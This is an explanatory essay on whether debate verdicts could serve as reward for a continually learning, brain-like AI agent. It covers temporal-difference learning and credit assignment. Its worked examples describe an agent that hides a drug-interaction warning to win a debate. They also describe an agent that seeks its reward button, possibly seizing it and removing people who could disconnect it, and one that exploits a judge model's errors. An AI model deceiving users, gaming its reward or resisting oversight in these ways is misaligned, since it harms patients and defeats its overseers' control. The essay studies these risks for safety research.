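# Debate verdicts as a reward signal for a continually learning, brain-like agent

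## What is a debate verdict, and what kind of agent would learn from it?

In AI safety, debate is a training game in which AI systems argue about an answer before a human or AI judge. The judge's decision, called the verdict, is turned into a numerical reward, so training makes winning arguments more likely and losing ones less likely. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*, and several groups have since trained language models with it.

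Those language models learn for a while and then stop, whereas brains keep learning. Since 2022 Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has been publishing a series of essays about an AI that would learn and plan by methods like the brain's. It would gather knowledge over one long life and choose its thoughts by learned estimates of how well they will turn out. Nobody has built such a brain-like agent or tested how debate verdicts would affect one, so any answer has to rely on indirect evidence from language models that did learn from verdicts, the theory of reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward), neuroscience, and studies of people who argue for a living.

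### One debate, from question to reward

Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. The proposer, which gives and defends an answer, says Bali. The critic, which attacks the answer, objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The proposer replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge, who had not thought about passports, now has to decide between them.

The arguments come from Irving and colleagues, but in their version one debater names Bali, the other names Alaska, and each attacks the other's choice. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind used the proposer and critic roles in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), where the debates were about mathematics problems. Their judge is a language model weaker than the debaters. They query it eight times on each debate, and the share of votes for the proposer is the proposer's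 reward, r. The critic receives 1 − r. In the holiday example, six of the eight votes for Bali would give the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

The two rewards are designed to always add up to one, so one debater can gain only if the other loses. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both seemed honest, but they realized that because nobody has a definition of honesty to check against, the pair could collude on statements that sound consistent but are false.

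In the DeepMind set-up, one model plays both debaters under different prompts and learns from both roles. Each debater reasons privately before writing a reply, and the judge sees only the reply. The judge stays fixed during training and rules on whether the proposer's final answer is correct, regardless of what it thinks of the reasoning. Irving and colleagues had suggested a different instruction, to pick whoever "said the most useful true thing". The meaning of a verdict can therefore vary with the judge's instructions.

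### Why anyone would train on verdicts

The case for debate starts from the fact that some tasks are harder for humans to supervise than others. A person can demonstrate some tasks. There are others that a person cannot perform but can recognise when done well, such as a robot doing a backflip, an example from Irving and colleagues. In still harder tasks, the answers have flaws too subtle for the person to see. A system can be trained to point out these flaws, but its criticisms may also be hard to judge, and may themselves be flawed. Debate allows each criticism to be criticised in turn until the dispute reaches a statement that the judge can check.

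The board game Go gives a clear example of the idea. A novice can't judge a single move by a superhuman program. But a second copy of the program can answer with its best countermove, the first can reply, and so on until the game ends, when the novice only has to count the score. For arguments in ordinary language, the hope rests on the central claim of Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others, and they support it with a theoretical argument that assumes the debaters play perfectly.

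Other training signals have known defects. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) notes that people who rate answers tend to favour flattering ones, and that automatic checkers can pass work that does not do what the user wanted. A judge who hears only from an answer's author is also poorly placed to evaluate it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) attributes the benefit of debate to the independent critic, who can bring up evidence that the author would leave out. Debate still depends on the judge, because a critic who exposes a real flaw can lose if the judge does not recognise it.

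Debate is proposed primarily as a training method, not as a contest for users to watch. Irving and colleagues describe alignment, the problem of making an AI system's behaviour match human values, as "a training-time problem", because the incentives of a finished system are hard to repair. After training, their system gives its answer without an opponent or a judge, though it may rehearse a debate internally to strengthen that answer. The verdicts can therefore help only through what the system learned from them during training, so it matters what kind of learner it is.

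### The brain-like agent

Byrnes, in *A new version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety" is out!* (2026), describes the human brain as running a "yet-to-be-invented variation" on model-based reinforcement learning. "Model-based" means that the learner can predict the results of its actions and use those predictions to plan. *Two subsystems* (2026), the third essay in the series, divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that the genome specifies. The learning part, which includes the cortex, makes up more than nine tenths of the brain by volume. Its output is more or less random at first and becomes useful through experience. The other part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, holds innate circuits that, among other things, send rewards to the learning part. Byrnes uses these innate circuits to explain why squirrels become good at squirrel things and humans at human things, even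 though their learning machinery is broadly similar.

An artificial agent on this plan would have a *world model*, its learned store of concepts and predictions about the world and itself. It would also have *thought assessors*, learned predictors that each score a thought on one quality. The most important is the *value function*, which estimates how much reward the thought leads to. Another might estimate how honest the thought is. Finally, the agent would have a *reward function*, mostly written by its designers, which produces the signal the agent learns its values from.

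The agent could be the critic in the holiday debate. Its world model first produces the thought of attacking the beaches. The assessors score this thought, and the value function's score is low because complaints about beaches have seldom won. The thought fades, and the thought of checking how long a passport takes replaces it. This one scores high, so it persists, leads to thoughts about processing times and travel dates, and ends in a written objection. For most of this process, the reward function has no information of its own about whether things are going well, so it leaves the learned scores in place. Occasionally it does have such information, and it overrides the score with a different number. The assessors then adjust so that their scores are closer to the correction next time.

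The reward function depends on the scores because it cannot interpret the agent's thoughts directly. Designers write the function before the agent has learned anything, so they cannot know which of its millions of connections will encode the concept "passport". Byrnes makes the same point about the brainstem, which has no direct access to ideas like debt, popularity or soy sauce. Simple code can use a score because it is a number in a known place.

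Programmers choose what goes into the reward function. Byrnes expects them to include drives unlike anything in a human or an animal, unless somebody works to prevent it. One possible example he gives is a drive to increase a company's bank balance. He also lists a drive to do whatever the supervisor wants, but notes that nobody knows how to write it.

This picture is one researcher's synthesis of a large and disputed literature. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* calls it "remarkable", but the essay's author had been arguing since 2016 that evolution built many specific training signals into the brain, and so was already inclined to agree. By Byrnes's own account, computational neuroscientists such as Randall O'Reilly would probably accept most of the claim that the cortex learns from scratch, while evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides would probably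 reject it. Engineers could build an agent with these parts even if the brain turned out to work differently. But if people have a good deal of innate knowledge, then what a career of arguing does to a lawyer is a weaker guide to what it would do to a machine that started with none.

Experiments on language-model debaters may only partly apply to a brain-like agent. Byrnes holds that language models get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitating human text, with reinforcement learning added on top, and calls them and reinforcement-learning agents "profoundly different algorithm classes". The experiments still seem relevant for learning which arguments a given judge rewards, since the judge applies the same preferences to any debater. But how a debater's knowledge and motives change under that reward depends on how the debater learns, so Byrnes's warning is a serious concern there.

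### Reward, value and the temporal-difference error

*Reward* is the number the reward function outputs at a given moment. *Value* is the agent's estimate of the reward still to come. A proposer halfway through a debate has received no reward yet, but its position may already be strong or hopeless, and value expresses this as a number.

Since rewards are rare and thoughts are many, the agent needs a way to improve its estimates between rewards. *Temporal-difference learning* does it by comparing each estimate with the one that follows. The gap is the temporal-difference error, written with the Greek letter delta:

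δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V(now) is the value the agent assigned to its situation a moment ago, and V(next) is the value it assigns to the situation that followed. The reward received between the two is r. In a debate, r is zero at every step until the verdict, when it becomes the debater's share of the votes. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The error is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the new situation, minus the value the agent had assigned to the old one. After each step, the agent adds a small fraction of this error to V(now).

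Here is the proposer example again, with γ set to 1 and invented numbers. After answering "Bali", the proposer expects a verdict of 0.6. The critic raises the passport problem, and the estimate falls to 0.3. No reward has arrived, so δ = 0 + 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, and the agent lowers the value of opening with Bali before any judge has voted. It then thinks of the expedited service, and the estimate rises to 0.5, so δ = 0 + 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2. The verdict is 0.75. If nothing after the debate counts, V(next) is zero and δ = 0.75 + 0 − 0.5 = +0.25. The verdict is better than expected, so the agent raises its estimate for that last position from 0.5 to 0.525 if it corrects a tenth of the error each time.

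Textbooks define value as the discounted sum of all future rewards. Byrnes suspects that the brain's version is closer to a forecast of the next correction from the reward function, whenever it comes. Within a single debate where the only reward comes at the end, the two are the same if there is no discounting.

### Learning that never stops

Developers normally train a language model, pick one saved copy of its weights (a checkpoint), and deploy it with those weights frozen. The weights are the numbers that hold what the model has learned. *Memento-Skills* (2026) describes most language-model agents as frozen in this way, so that on a new task they have only what their weights already contain and whatever fits into their input text. The paper gives the agent an external file of skills, which the agent rewrites after each task and consults before the next, while its weights stay the same.

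The brain-like agent's continual learning has no such division. The process that taught the agent what a passport is in its first month still runs in its tenth year, and a real user's question changes the agent in the same way as an exercise does. Today's networks are not good at this. A 2026 lecture at McGill University reviews findings that deep networks gradually lose their capacity to learn when trained on one task after another, along with partial remedies such as resetting a small fraction of the network's units during training. The brain-like agent would need a better solution than these.

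Kenton and colleagues point out that long debate training against a fixed judge can take a model past its best, and that without knowing the true answers, nobody can tell which saved checkpoint was the best one. They conclude that training has to settle into good behaviour and stay there. This stability is essential for a continual learner. Its owners could save a snapshot, but freezing the agent would remove the ability to keep learning that made the design attractive. If they let it run, each new verdict changes it.

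A continually learning agent has no separate copy for use, which disrupts the plan of debating during training and only answering questions afterwards. Either the verdicts continue for as long as the agent works, or they end and the agent keeps learning from whatever other rewards it receives. Continuing them takes a lot of human time, which Irving and colleagues foresaw, so they suggested training a model to predict the human judge and letting it decide most debates. If the verdicts end, nothing stops later learning from changing what they taught. Continual learning also makes outside checks less useful. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of letting a released model keep learning is the loss of its certification, because every safety review and test report refers to one exact set of weights. Finding a fair opponent gets harder too. Irving and colleagues keep the debaters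 evenly matched by giving both the same weights, but two copies of a continual learner start to differ with their first separate experience.

Training leaves traces of the judge's habits in a language model's weights, but the model starts each debate with no memory of earlier ones. A brain-like agent could remember that a particular judge voted against one of its arguments, and that a shorter version of the same argument later won. Irving and colleagues allowed for debaters that use information from past debates, but argued that this makes no difference to optimal play, because a perfect player in a zero-sum game may as well treat each round as new. An agent that is still learning is not a perfect player, and neither is its opponent, so remembering a judge's weaknesses can help it win debates.

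## Where in the agent could a verdict enter?

A brain-like agent has several parts that learn, each from a different kind of signal, so its designers have to choose where to connect the verdict. They could deliver it as a reward, with or without the agent seeing them do it. They could use it to train a thought assessor, or to train a model that imitates the judge. Or they could just tell the agent who won. Predictions about these options rest on theory, mostly Byrnes's, and on analogies with people.

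Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks what to take for a sore knee. The agent, as proposer, recommends paracetamol (acetaminophen) because ibuprofen combined with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding. The critic replies that ibuprofen works better on a swollen joint and that a few days of it will do no harm. While preparing its answer, the agent remembers that taking paracetamol every day can also strengthen warfarin's effect, so the patient may need extra blood tests. The patient ought to know this, but the critic has missed it, and the agent could lose the debate by admitting it. The agent leaves it out and wins six of the judge's eight votes, a verdict of 0.75.

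### Why the judge can't simply be the reward function

The most direct plan is to replace the reward function with the judge, who would score every thought as it occurs. A judge who saw the agent decide to keep quiet about the blood tests could punish that decision immediately. Byrnes calls this plan wildly unrealistic. An agent running at human speed might have ten thoughts a second, and each would need a reward and perhaps dozens of other corrections. At that rate, a ten-minute debate contains 6,000 thoughts. Byrnes also expects brain-like AIs to run at ten to a hundred times human speed, and millions of them to exist soon after the first.

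The judge could not understand the agent's thoughts even if the agent were slowed down. The thoughts are patterns of activity in a world model that the agent built itself, and some stand for concepts that no human has. Byrnes compares evaluating them to judging how the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is doing in a game by reading a printout of the connections in his brain.

One reader of the series objected to this comparison because Carlsen's own brainstem can't follow his chess either, yet still rewards him. The reader argued that people in the brainstem's position would train thought assessors to track things that people understand, and would respond to those outputs rather than try to read activity patterns. Byrnes agreed and revised the passage in March 2026. He now answers that a person could perhaps grade a scorecard of qualities such as honesty and rule-following, but would add nothing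 by doing so. Everyone already knows that honesty is good, so a line of code can reward a high honesty score much faster than a person could.

That seems right for qualities that are always good. It is less complete for debate, where the judge has to decide whether paracetamol is the better advice, and the answer isn't in the code. The judge's knowledge could still influence the agent's thoughts indirectly, if an assessor learned from the judge's verdicts.

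Using another AI as the judge doesn't help much. Byrnes doubts that an AI could read the thoughts of an equally capable one in real time, even with a thousandfold speed advantage. The designers would also need a trustworthy AI to begin with, and if they had one, he thinks they would do better to use it directly on human problems.

A judge can still grade what the agent says. Byrnes suggests thinking of a reward button as a sensory input, wired into the reward function much as the tongue's nerves are wired into the brainstem. The designers' code then determines how the signal is used. It could use the verdict unchanged as the reward, or add it to other rewards, such as one for curiosity.

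In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes calls a reward *behaviourist* if it depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world. A verdict passed directly to the agent as its reward is behaviourist. The agent would receive 0.75 whether it had forgotten about the blood tests or hidden them.

### A button pressed in view

Suppose the agent watches on video as the judge decides and presses the reward button. The value function changes when the reward arrives a moment later. Most of the credit goes to whatever reliably comes just before a reward, which here is the sight of the judge pressing the button. The medical advice gets less credit because it came minutes earlier and similar advice has sometimes lost.

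*Reward button alignment* (Byrnes, 2025) compares the button to an addictive drug. Hearing about a drug doesn't addict anyone, but a few doses can, and Byrnes thinks a few presses would make a brain-like agent want more. He doesn't think reinforcement learning always requires the millions of rewards that the game-playing program AlphaZero needed to become good at Go, since a person can make elaborate plans to return to a restaurant after one delicious meal. The agent would need to understand the world fairly well before the first press, and any other rewards would have to be too weak to outweigh the button.

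In *Self-dialogue* (2025), Byrnes writes an argument between an optimistic and a pessimistic version of himself about what such an agent would want. The pessimist imagines a machine that hands out a cookie whenever a cloud passes overhead. Its owner comes to want the cookies but has no particular feelings about clouds, and would happily break into the machine if there were no other consequences. The debating agent would likewise have no particular feelings about good medical advice, and would give it as long as that was the easiest way to get the button pressed.

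An agent that wants its reward button pressed could be useful for a while. Byrnes imagines promising to press the button if the agent builds a profitable business, or pressing it for whichever of two copies argues more convincingly. He still calls the plan terrible, because the agent would also have a reason to seize the button and get rid of anyone who might disconnect it.

A commenter doubted that the agent's desire would stay this simple, since human addicts often want to stop wanting the drug. Byrnes answered that addicts have many other drives competing with their desire for the drug, and that his plan removes the competing drives first. That answer holds if the agent's designers follow his plan. An agent with several strong drives might be as conflicted as a person, and its behaviour would be harder to predict.

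### A reward that arrives without warning

Designers could hide the reward button from the agent by pausing it while the judge scores its reply. In the set-up that Byrnes describes in *Self-dialogue*, the pause begins when the agent sends the reply, and the reward goes straight into the agent as it resumes. No time has passed from the agent's point of view, so the reward seems to come from the act of sending. The value function raises its estimate for sending that reply and for the thoughts that led up to it. Byrnes expects that sending a good reply would come to feel satisfying in itself, like swallowing food when hungry.

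His optimist supports this with a thought experiment. A stranger behind a one-way mirror secretly controls an implant in someone's brain and triggers a reward whenever the person looks at wispy clouds, so the person comes to like looking at them. If the stranger then walks out and explains the implant, the person does not immediately stop liking clouds. A hidden verdict is therefore more likely than a visible button to make the agent value the debating itself.

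Several features of a good debate come before the reward, and the agent has to work out which of them matters. The reply is usually both medically correct and the sort of thing this judge finds convincing. If the judge decides correctly in 90 debates out of 100, an agent that predicts its rewards from medical correctness will be wrong ten times. If it predicts them from what it has learned about the judge, it might be wrong only twice, and its values will shift towards the better predictor. Byrnes's pessimist makes the same argument without numbers, holding that a capable agent would form a concept like "how humans would evaluate this" even if it never saw anyone evaluate anything. The warfarin debate would push the agent the same way, since it didn't mention the blood tests and then received a good reward.

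The optimist points out that this concept could mean either the judge's opinion under the present procedure or whatever number the procedure produces, even after the agent has interfered with it. Past debates fit both meanings, but only an agent with the second has a reason to interfere. Hiding the reward might therefore produce an agent that cares about the judge's approval but does not interfere with the judge. Byrnes does not rely on this, partly because he thinks rewarding outward behaviour teaches an agent to conceal misbehaviour.

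Secrecy would also be hard to maintain for years. An agent that keeps learning can read about how people train debaters, and it may notice that the clock has jumped. If it found a signal that came even half a second before each reward, it would start to want that signal, and the designers would have the same problem as with the visible button. A far-sighted agent might refuse to look for the signal, as people refuse to try addictive drugs, but it would need that foresight before it found the signal.

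### A label for a thought assessor

Designers could use verdicts to train a thought assessor to predict whether a claim would survive a debate. They would record the agent's pattern of activity as it made a claim, and use the verdict as a label to correct the assessor's score. After many debates, the assessor could score thoughts that no judge has seen, and the reward function could turn each score into a reward. Each verdict would change the assessor only once, but the assessor would keep changing the value function with every thought.

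If critics have often exposed missing drug interactions in earlier debates, the assessor gives a low score when the agent considers recommending paracetamol without mentioning the blood tests. The reward function then discourages that thought before the agent writes anything. The reward isn't behaviourist, because it depends on what the agent is thinking. That makes this the most attractive way to use verdicts as a training signal, at least in theory.

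The labels still come from judges who see only the arguments. The omission in the warfarin debate succeeded, so the assessor would learn that similar omissions succeed. Byrnes similarly argues that a label on an agent's actions can't distinguish saying something dishonest from getting caught saying it. Labels would also be noisy when a debate contains several claims. If the judge ruled only on the final answer, a true claim supporting a losing answer would get a low label.

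Designers could instead train the assessor on other people's behaviour. For example, they could show the agent videos and mark the moments when Alice deceives Bob, without letting the agent do anything risky. But the agent might learn to dislike deception between Alice and Bob without learning to dislike its own, which Byrnes calls the first-person problem. This is less of a problem for an assessor of whether claims survive debate, because "ibuprofen is risky with warfarin" is the same claim whoever makes it, so debates between strangers could supply the labels. Labels for honesty have to come from the agent's own case, because honesty depends on what the speaker believes.

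An agent would probably need both assessors, and the designers would have to combine their scores. Suppose that hiding the blood tests scores 0.95 for surviving debate and 0.2 for honesty, while mentioning them scores 0.4 and 0.7. Adding the scores gives 1.15 for hiding and 1.1 for mentioning, so the agent hides them. If the designers instead reject every thought scoring below 0.5 for honesty, the agent mentions them. Byrnes favours acceptability thresholds or strongly diminishing returns because, with simple addition, a very high score on one quality can make up for a disastrous score on another.

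The closest thing to a blueprint is *Brain-inspired LLM alignment*, which adapts Byrnes's scheme to a language model. Each thought is roughly one sentence of text, and the assessors are extra outputs attached to the model. The model proposes several possible next thoughts, the assessors score each one, and a fixed function combines each thought's scores into one number. The model keeps the thought with the highest number if that number is positive, and acts on it if the number is very high. The labels for training the assessors would come from existing AI systems, and debate verdicts could presumably replace them. The design is only a sketch, and its thoughts are in readable language, which makes them far easier to label than those of a brain-like agent.

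Continual learning makes this harder. Byrnes suggests freezing the assessors once the agent starts real work, but he is unsure that frozen assessors would keep up as the world model grows, and thinks the agent may have to return for more labelled examples. *My AGI safety research* (2025), his review of the year, lists the conflict with continual learning among his top concerns about planting desires directly in an agent. He is somewhat more hopeful that simple code could detect when an assessor is scoring unfamiliar thoughts, for example because its scores have become uncertain. The code could discourage such thoughts, though too much caution would stop the agent from getting anything done. It could also trigger a new debate on the doubtful claim and use the verdict as the missing label.

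### A model of the judge that pays continuously

Irving and colleagues suggested using a model of the human judge to decide debates. That model could also score each sentence as the agent writes it. Because its only input is the text, Byrnes would count its rewards as behaviourist, as he does those from reward models trained on human ratings.

The agent's own value function and the judge model both predict the verdict. When the value function is wrong, the next reward corrects it. But the judge model produces the rewards, so the agent learns any mistakes in them as if they were correct until somebody retrains the judge model on new verdicts.

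The designers also have to decide what to reward. If the reward after each sentence is the model's current forecast, ten sentences at 0.7 earn 7 points and five earn 3.5, so the agent learns to keep talking. Rewarding the change in the forecast after each sentence avoids this. If the forecast starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.75, the total reward is 0.25, however long the debate lasts (assuming the agent doesn't discount later rewards).

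Inputs that the model scores wrongly are much harder to deal with. Suppose the agent happens to put its paracetamol doses in a table, and the forecast rises from 0.70 to 0.78 because many past winners used tables. The agent now values tables, so next time it plans one, accidentally makes it slightly longer, and gets 0.81. It has started to move towards answers that the model overrates, without intending to fool anyone. The optimist in *Self-dialogue* objects that an agent plans for what it currently values and does not search for such errors. The pessimist accepts this but replies that random variation and reward are enough to find them.

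Byrnes thinks a trained model is probably worse than a human observer in this respect, because such models are known for strange outputs on unfamiliar inputs, and reinforcement learning will find and exploit those outputs. Penalising anything unfamiliar would also penalise original ideas. Fresh verdicts can remove the errors that human judges notice, but the judges will miss some. The agent would come to want whatever text scores well, which would at first be persuasive medical advice and could later be something much odder.

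### A verdict that carries no reward

Designers could also announce the result without attaching a reward. In Byrnes's picture, the world model learns by predicting what the agent will observe, and rewards train only the value function. This is why people who want a full wallet stop expecting one once they see that it's empty.

If the agent expected a verdict of 0.5 and received 0.75, its world model has to account for the difference. Paracetamol may be a better choice than the agent thought, or the judge may be bad at spotting omissions. The agent has some reason to favour the second explanation, because it knows about the blood tests and the judge evidently didn't ask about them. A verdict is evidence about both medicine and the judge, so an agent that knows more medicine than the judge will mostly learn about the judge.

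The agent would use the information for whatever it already wanted, and would not directly come to want anything new. Discovering that the judge missed the interaction is a reason to mention the blood tests next time if the agent cares about the patient, but a reason to leave them out again if it cares about winning. New beliefs can still affect motivation indirectly, because a plan becomes less attractive once the agent expects it to cause bleeding. An agent with a curiosity drive would also get some reward from any surprising verdict, so information and reward would not be perfectly separate.

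If verdicts are used only as information, the designers still need a reward function. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes imagines future researchers who have a slot in their code labelled "reward function" and don't know what to put in it. The agent can also study the judge whenever it learns how a debate ended.

| How the verdict enters | What changes | When | What the agent would probably come to want | Effect of winning the warfarin debate |
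|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button pressed in view | Value function | Just after the press | Button presses, however it can get them | The sight of a press gains value |
| Hidden reward | Value function | When the agent resumes | To send replies that this judge would approve | Sending a reply without the warning gains value |
| Label for a thought assessor | Assessor, then value function | Assessor after each debate; value function with each thought | Thoughts that resemble claims that survived | The omission gets a higher survival score |
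| Model of the judge | Value function, and the model whenever designers retrain it | Value function with each sentence | Text that the model scores highly, errors included | Retraining on this verdict makes the model favour similar omissions |
| Information only | World model | When the agent hears the result | Nothing new directly | The agent learns that this judge can miss an omission |

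## How could one late verdict train thousands of earlier thoughts?

At ten thoughts a second, a brain-like agent has about 6,000 thoughts in a ten-minute debate and then receives a single number. If the verdict is a win or a loss, it carries at most one bit of information. A judge who votes eight times can give nine different scores, which carry at most 3.2 bits. In the warfarin debate, the agent received its score of 0.75 after it had recalled the bleeding risk, decided to leave out the blood tests, worked on its wording, and perhaps thought about something else for a while.

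*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which earlier steps deserve credit or blame for a result. A chess player can make a series of good moves and still lose, as the textbook section *Process Oversight* points out, and the loss alone doesn't show which move was the mistake. Nobody has measured how a brain-like agent would handle this problem, so the relevant evidence comes from reinforcement learning theory, game-playing programs, language models and mice.

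Developers of language models often give every step the same credit. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a review of 69 papers on the subject, describes how a popular training method called GRPO does this. The model writes several answers to one question, and every word in an answer gets that answer's reward minus the group's average. This works reasonably well for a single stretch of reasoning, where only a few decisions matter. For an agent that takes 100 turns, Zhang estimates that the signal for each action is roughly 100 times weaker relative to the noise. If a wrong action on the third turn makes the agent fail, dozens of correct later actions get the same penalty. In the warfarin debate, equal credit would reward the agent's daydreams as much as its thoughts about pharmacology.

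### Moving value back through a debate

Most reinforcement-learning programs discount later rewards, and the discount compounds with every step. A verdict 6,000 thoughts away has a weight of γ multiplied by itself 6,000 times, so small changes in γ make an enormous difference:

| Discount factor γ per thought | Weight of the verdict for the first thought | Time before the verdict at which its weight is about 0.37 |
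|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 6.5 × 10⁻²⁷ | 10 seconds |
| 0.999 | 0.0025 | 100 seconds |
| 0.9999 | 0.55 | 17 minutes |

A discount factor of 0.99 is common in games, but here it would erase the first thought's credit. Designers could choose 0.9999 or even 1, but they usually don't. Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, explain that the further ahead an agent counts its rewards, the more unrelated rewards get mixed into its estimate of each action. At 0.9999, a continual learner that starts another debate straight away would also give the next debate's verdict a weight of 0.55 when it evaluates the last thought of this debate.

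Even without discounting, one-step temporal-difference learning is slow. Suppose the agent has the same 6,000 thoughts in every debate, always wins with a verdict of 1, starts with all its values at zero, and corrects a tenth of each error. In the first debate, nothing changes until the verdict, when the value of the last thought rises to 0.1. In the second debate, the thought before it leads to something worth 0.1, so its value rises to 0.01. In the third debate, the value of the third thought from the end rises to 0.001. Value moves back one thought per debate, so the first thought's value stays at zero until debate 6,000. The first thought takes about 60,000 debates to reach half its correct value, which is more than a year of non-stop debating.

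A real agent would not repeat itself like this. Its value function would apply what it learned about one thought to similar thoughts, and it could replay old debates from memory without a judge. Both would make learning much faster. However, *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer et al., 2018) proves that in the delayed-reward problems it analyses, the number of updates temporal-difference learning needs grows exponentially with the delay.

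*Eligibility traces* are the traditional way to speed up learning. Each thought leaves a mark that fades with time. When a temporal-difference error occurs, the agent updates every marked thought at once, in proportion to the mark's remaining strength. A thought k steps before the error gets a weight of (γλ)^k, where λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how slowly the marks fade. If λ is 0, only the latest thought changes, as in the one-step method. With γ at 0.9999 and λ at 0.9, the value Arjona-Medina and colleagues used in their comparisons, the weight falls below 1% after 44 thoughts, or 4.4 seconds. Raising λ to 0.99 extends this to about 45 seconds. If λ is 1, the first debate already changes the value of its first thought, with a weight of 0.55.

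Faster spread brings more noise. When λ is 1, everything unexpected that happens between a thought and the verdict affects that thought's update, including the critic's mistakes and the judge's lapses of attention. Suppose that recalling the bleeding risk raises the chance of winning from 50% to 51%. An agent that learned only from wins and losses would need about 20,000 debates with that thought and 20,000 without it before the difference was twice its standard error. The one-step method avoids most of this noise because it compares each thought only with the next estimate, but the agent then copies any error in that estimate.

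Traces also treat time as the only measure of relevance, a cruder fault that Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) point out in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*. If the agent spent its last few seconds before the verdict choosing a font, that choice gets more credit than its earlier reasoning about pharmacology.

### Finding the thoughts that mattered

Arjona-Medina and colleagues use a method they call return decomposition to try to move the reward to the steps that earned it. They collect finished episodes, which here would be debates with their verdicts, and train a network to predict the final result at every step, using only what has happened up to that point. Each step's new reward is the change in the prediction. They add any difference between the last prediction and the actual result at the end, so the total reward stays the same.

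In the warfarin debate, the forecast might start at 0.50 and rise to 0.65 when the agent recalls the bleeding risk. It stays there while the agent works on its wording, then rises to 0.72 when the agent decides to leave out the blood tests. The verdict is 0.75. Recalling the risk gets 0.15 of credit, the wording gets none, and the omission gets 0.07. A predictor with access to the agent's thoughts credits the omission because it helped the agent win. With better credit assignment, the agent would therefore learn sooner to leave out such information.

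Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that redistributing rewards in this way leaves the best strategy unchanged, even if the network's predictions are poor. Good predictions only help the agent find that strategy faster. Because the best strategy stays the same, redistribution can't correct a judge who rewards the wrong thing.

They tested the method on small artificial problems and on Atari games. In one artificial problem, the correct first two moves out of twenty lost 50 points immediately and earned 150 at the end, while any other opening earned 50 immediately. Their program learned the correct opening significantly faster than every method they compared it with. Across 52 Atari games, adding return decomposition to a standard learning program gave higher final scores in 29 and lower ones in 23, with the clearest gains in games with long delays before rewards.

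Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that their network struggles with very long sequences and can produce spurious rewards. For Atari games, they cut the sequences into chunks of 500 frames, a twelfth the length of a debate of 6,000 thoughts. Length may be less of a problem now, since Zhang describes language-model agents whose records run to hundreds of thousands of words or word fragments. The shortage of verdicts is still a problem, because the predictor has to learn from the same few bits of information as the agent. Later methods are simpler but less accurate. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that spreads the result evenly over all steps, and another that fits rewards to random samples of steps as a compromise.

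Hung and colleagues use an agent's memories to decide which earlier moments get credit. The agent stores a memory of each moment and retrieves old ones to estimate how well it is doing. When it retrieves a memory strongly enough, the algorithm adds the agent's current value estimate, as an artificial reward, to the moment when that memory formed, without passing credit through the moments in between.

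In the test, an agent in a simulated building could pick up a key, then collected apples for points, and finally reached a locked door with a reward behind it. Agents without this mechanism did not reliably pick up the key. The agent with it learned to do so because it recalled the key when it stood in front of the door. When the apples gave nearly the same number of points each time, even a simple agent without discounting could learn about the key. As the apple rewards became more variable, that agent got worse and eventually failed. The variation in apple rewards contributed to the difficulty at least as much as the delay did.

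A debater could benefit in the same way. If it feels confident in the ninth minute because it remembers an article about warfarin that it read in the first, the credit goes straight back to reading the article. An agent with a long memory could even send credit back to things it read years before the debate, though whether designers should allow that is a separate question. But recalling something doesn't make it the cause of success. Hung and colleagues found that mistaken retrievals can send credit to the wrong moments. On one task that didn't need long-range credit, their agent also did slightly worse than the same agent without the mechanism.

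Harutyunyan and colleagues' method starts from the result and estimates how likely it is that the agent took a particular action, rather than estimating how the action will affect the result. It then divides that probability by how often the agent takes the action anyway.

Suppose the agent wins half of its debates about painkillers. It cites a clinical guideline in 20% of all these debates and in 30% of the ones it wins. The ratio is 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5, so the chance of winning after citing a guideline is 1.5 times the usual 0.5, or 0.75. If the agent uses bullet points in 90% of all the debates and in 90% of the wins, the ratio is 1 and bullet points get no credit, no matter how late in the debate they appear.

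The comparison has to be between similar situations, since guidelines may exist mainly for easy questions. The agent also has to learn these probabilities. Harutyunyan and colleagues showed that the method works on small illustrative problems, but *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists learning the probabilities from limited data among the practical questions they left open.

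**Scoring each turn.** Judges could also score each reply during the debate. If the agent writes six replies in ten minutes, each score covers about 1,000 thoughts instead of 6,000. Many language-model developers now do something similar with *process reward models*, which score each step of reasoning. Zhang regards these models as a form of credit assignment because they divide one final result among many steps.

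Some developers score steps without asking anyone to judge them. They let the model continue several times from a given step and count how often it reaches the right answer. If six of eight continuations succeed from one step and only two of eight from the next, the model probably made a mistake in between. Another method, SPRO, removes a step and measures how much the chance of a correct answer falls. According to Zhang, its developers reported 3.4 times the training efficiency of GRPO.

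These methods work well in mathematics because a computer can check the final answers, but in debate every continuation needs a verdict. Scoring 20 positions in one debate, with eight continuations from each, would take 160 more verdicts, so a model of the judge would probably have to supply most of them. The alternative is to score the steps directly, but *Process Oversight* notes that judging whether each step is right takes more expertise than checking a result. Step scores can also create new incentives. According to Zhang, the argument behind a method called PURE is that adding up step scores lets a model offset an error with many safe, high-scoring steps. PURE therefore values a position by its worst future step.

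Rerunning a debate is also harder with a continual learner. Zhang points out that giving a language model the same text again does not restore its exact internal state, and proves that a record of text, actions and results may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or hurt. For a brain-like agent, the relevant state includes everything it has learned so far. Its designers could copy both debaters before each turn, but a human judge would still remember the argument from the earlier run.

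### How far back dopamine reaches

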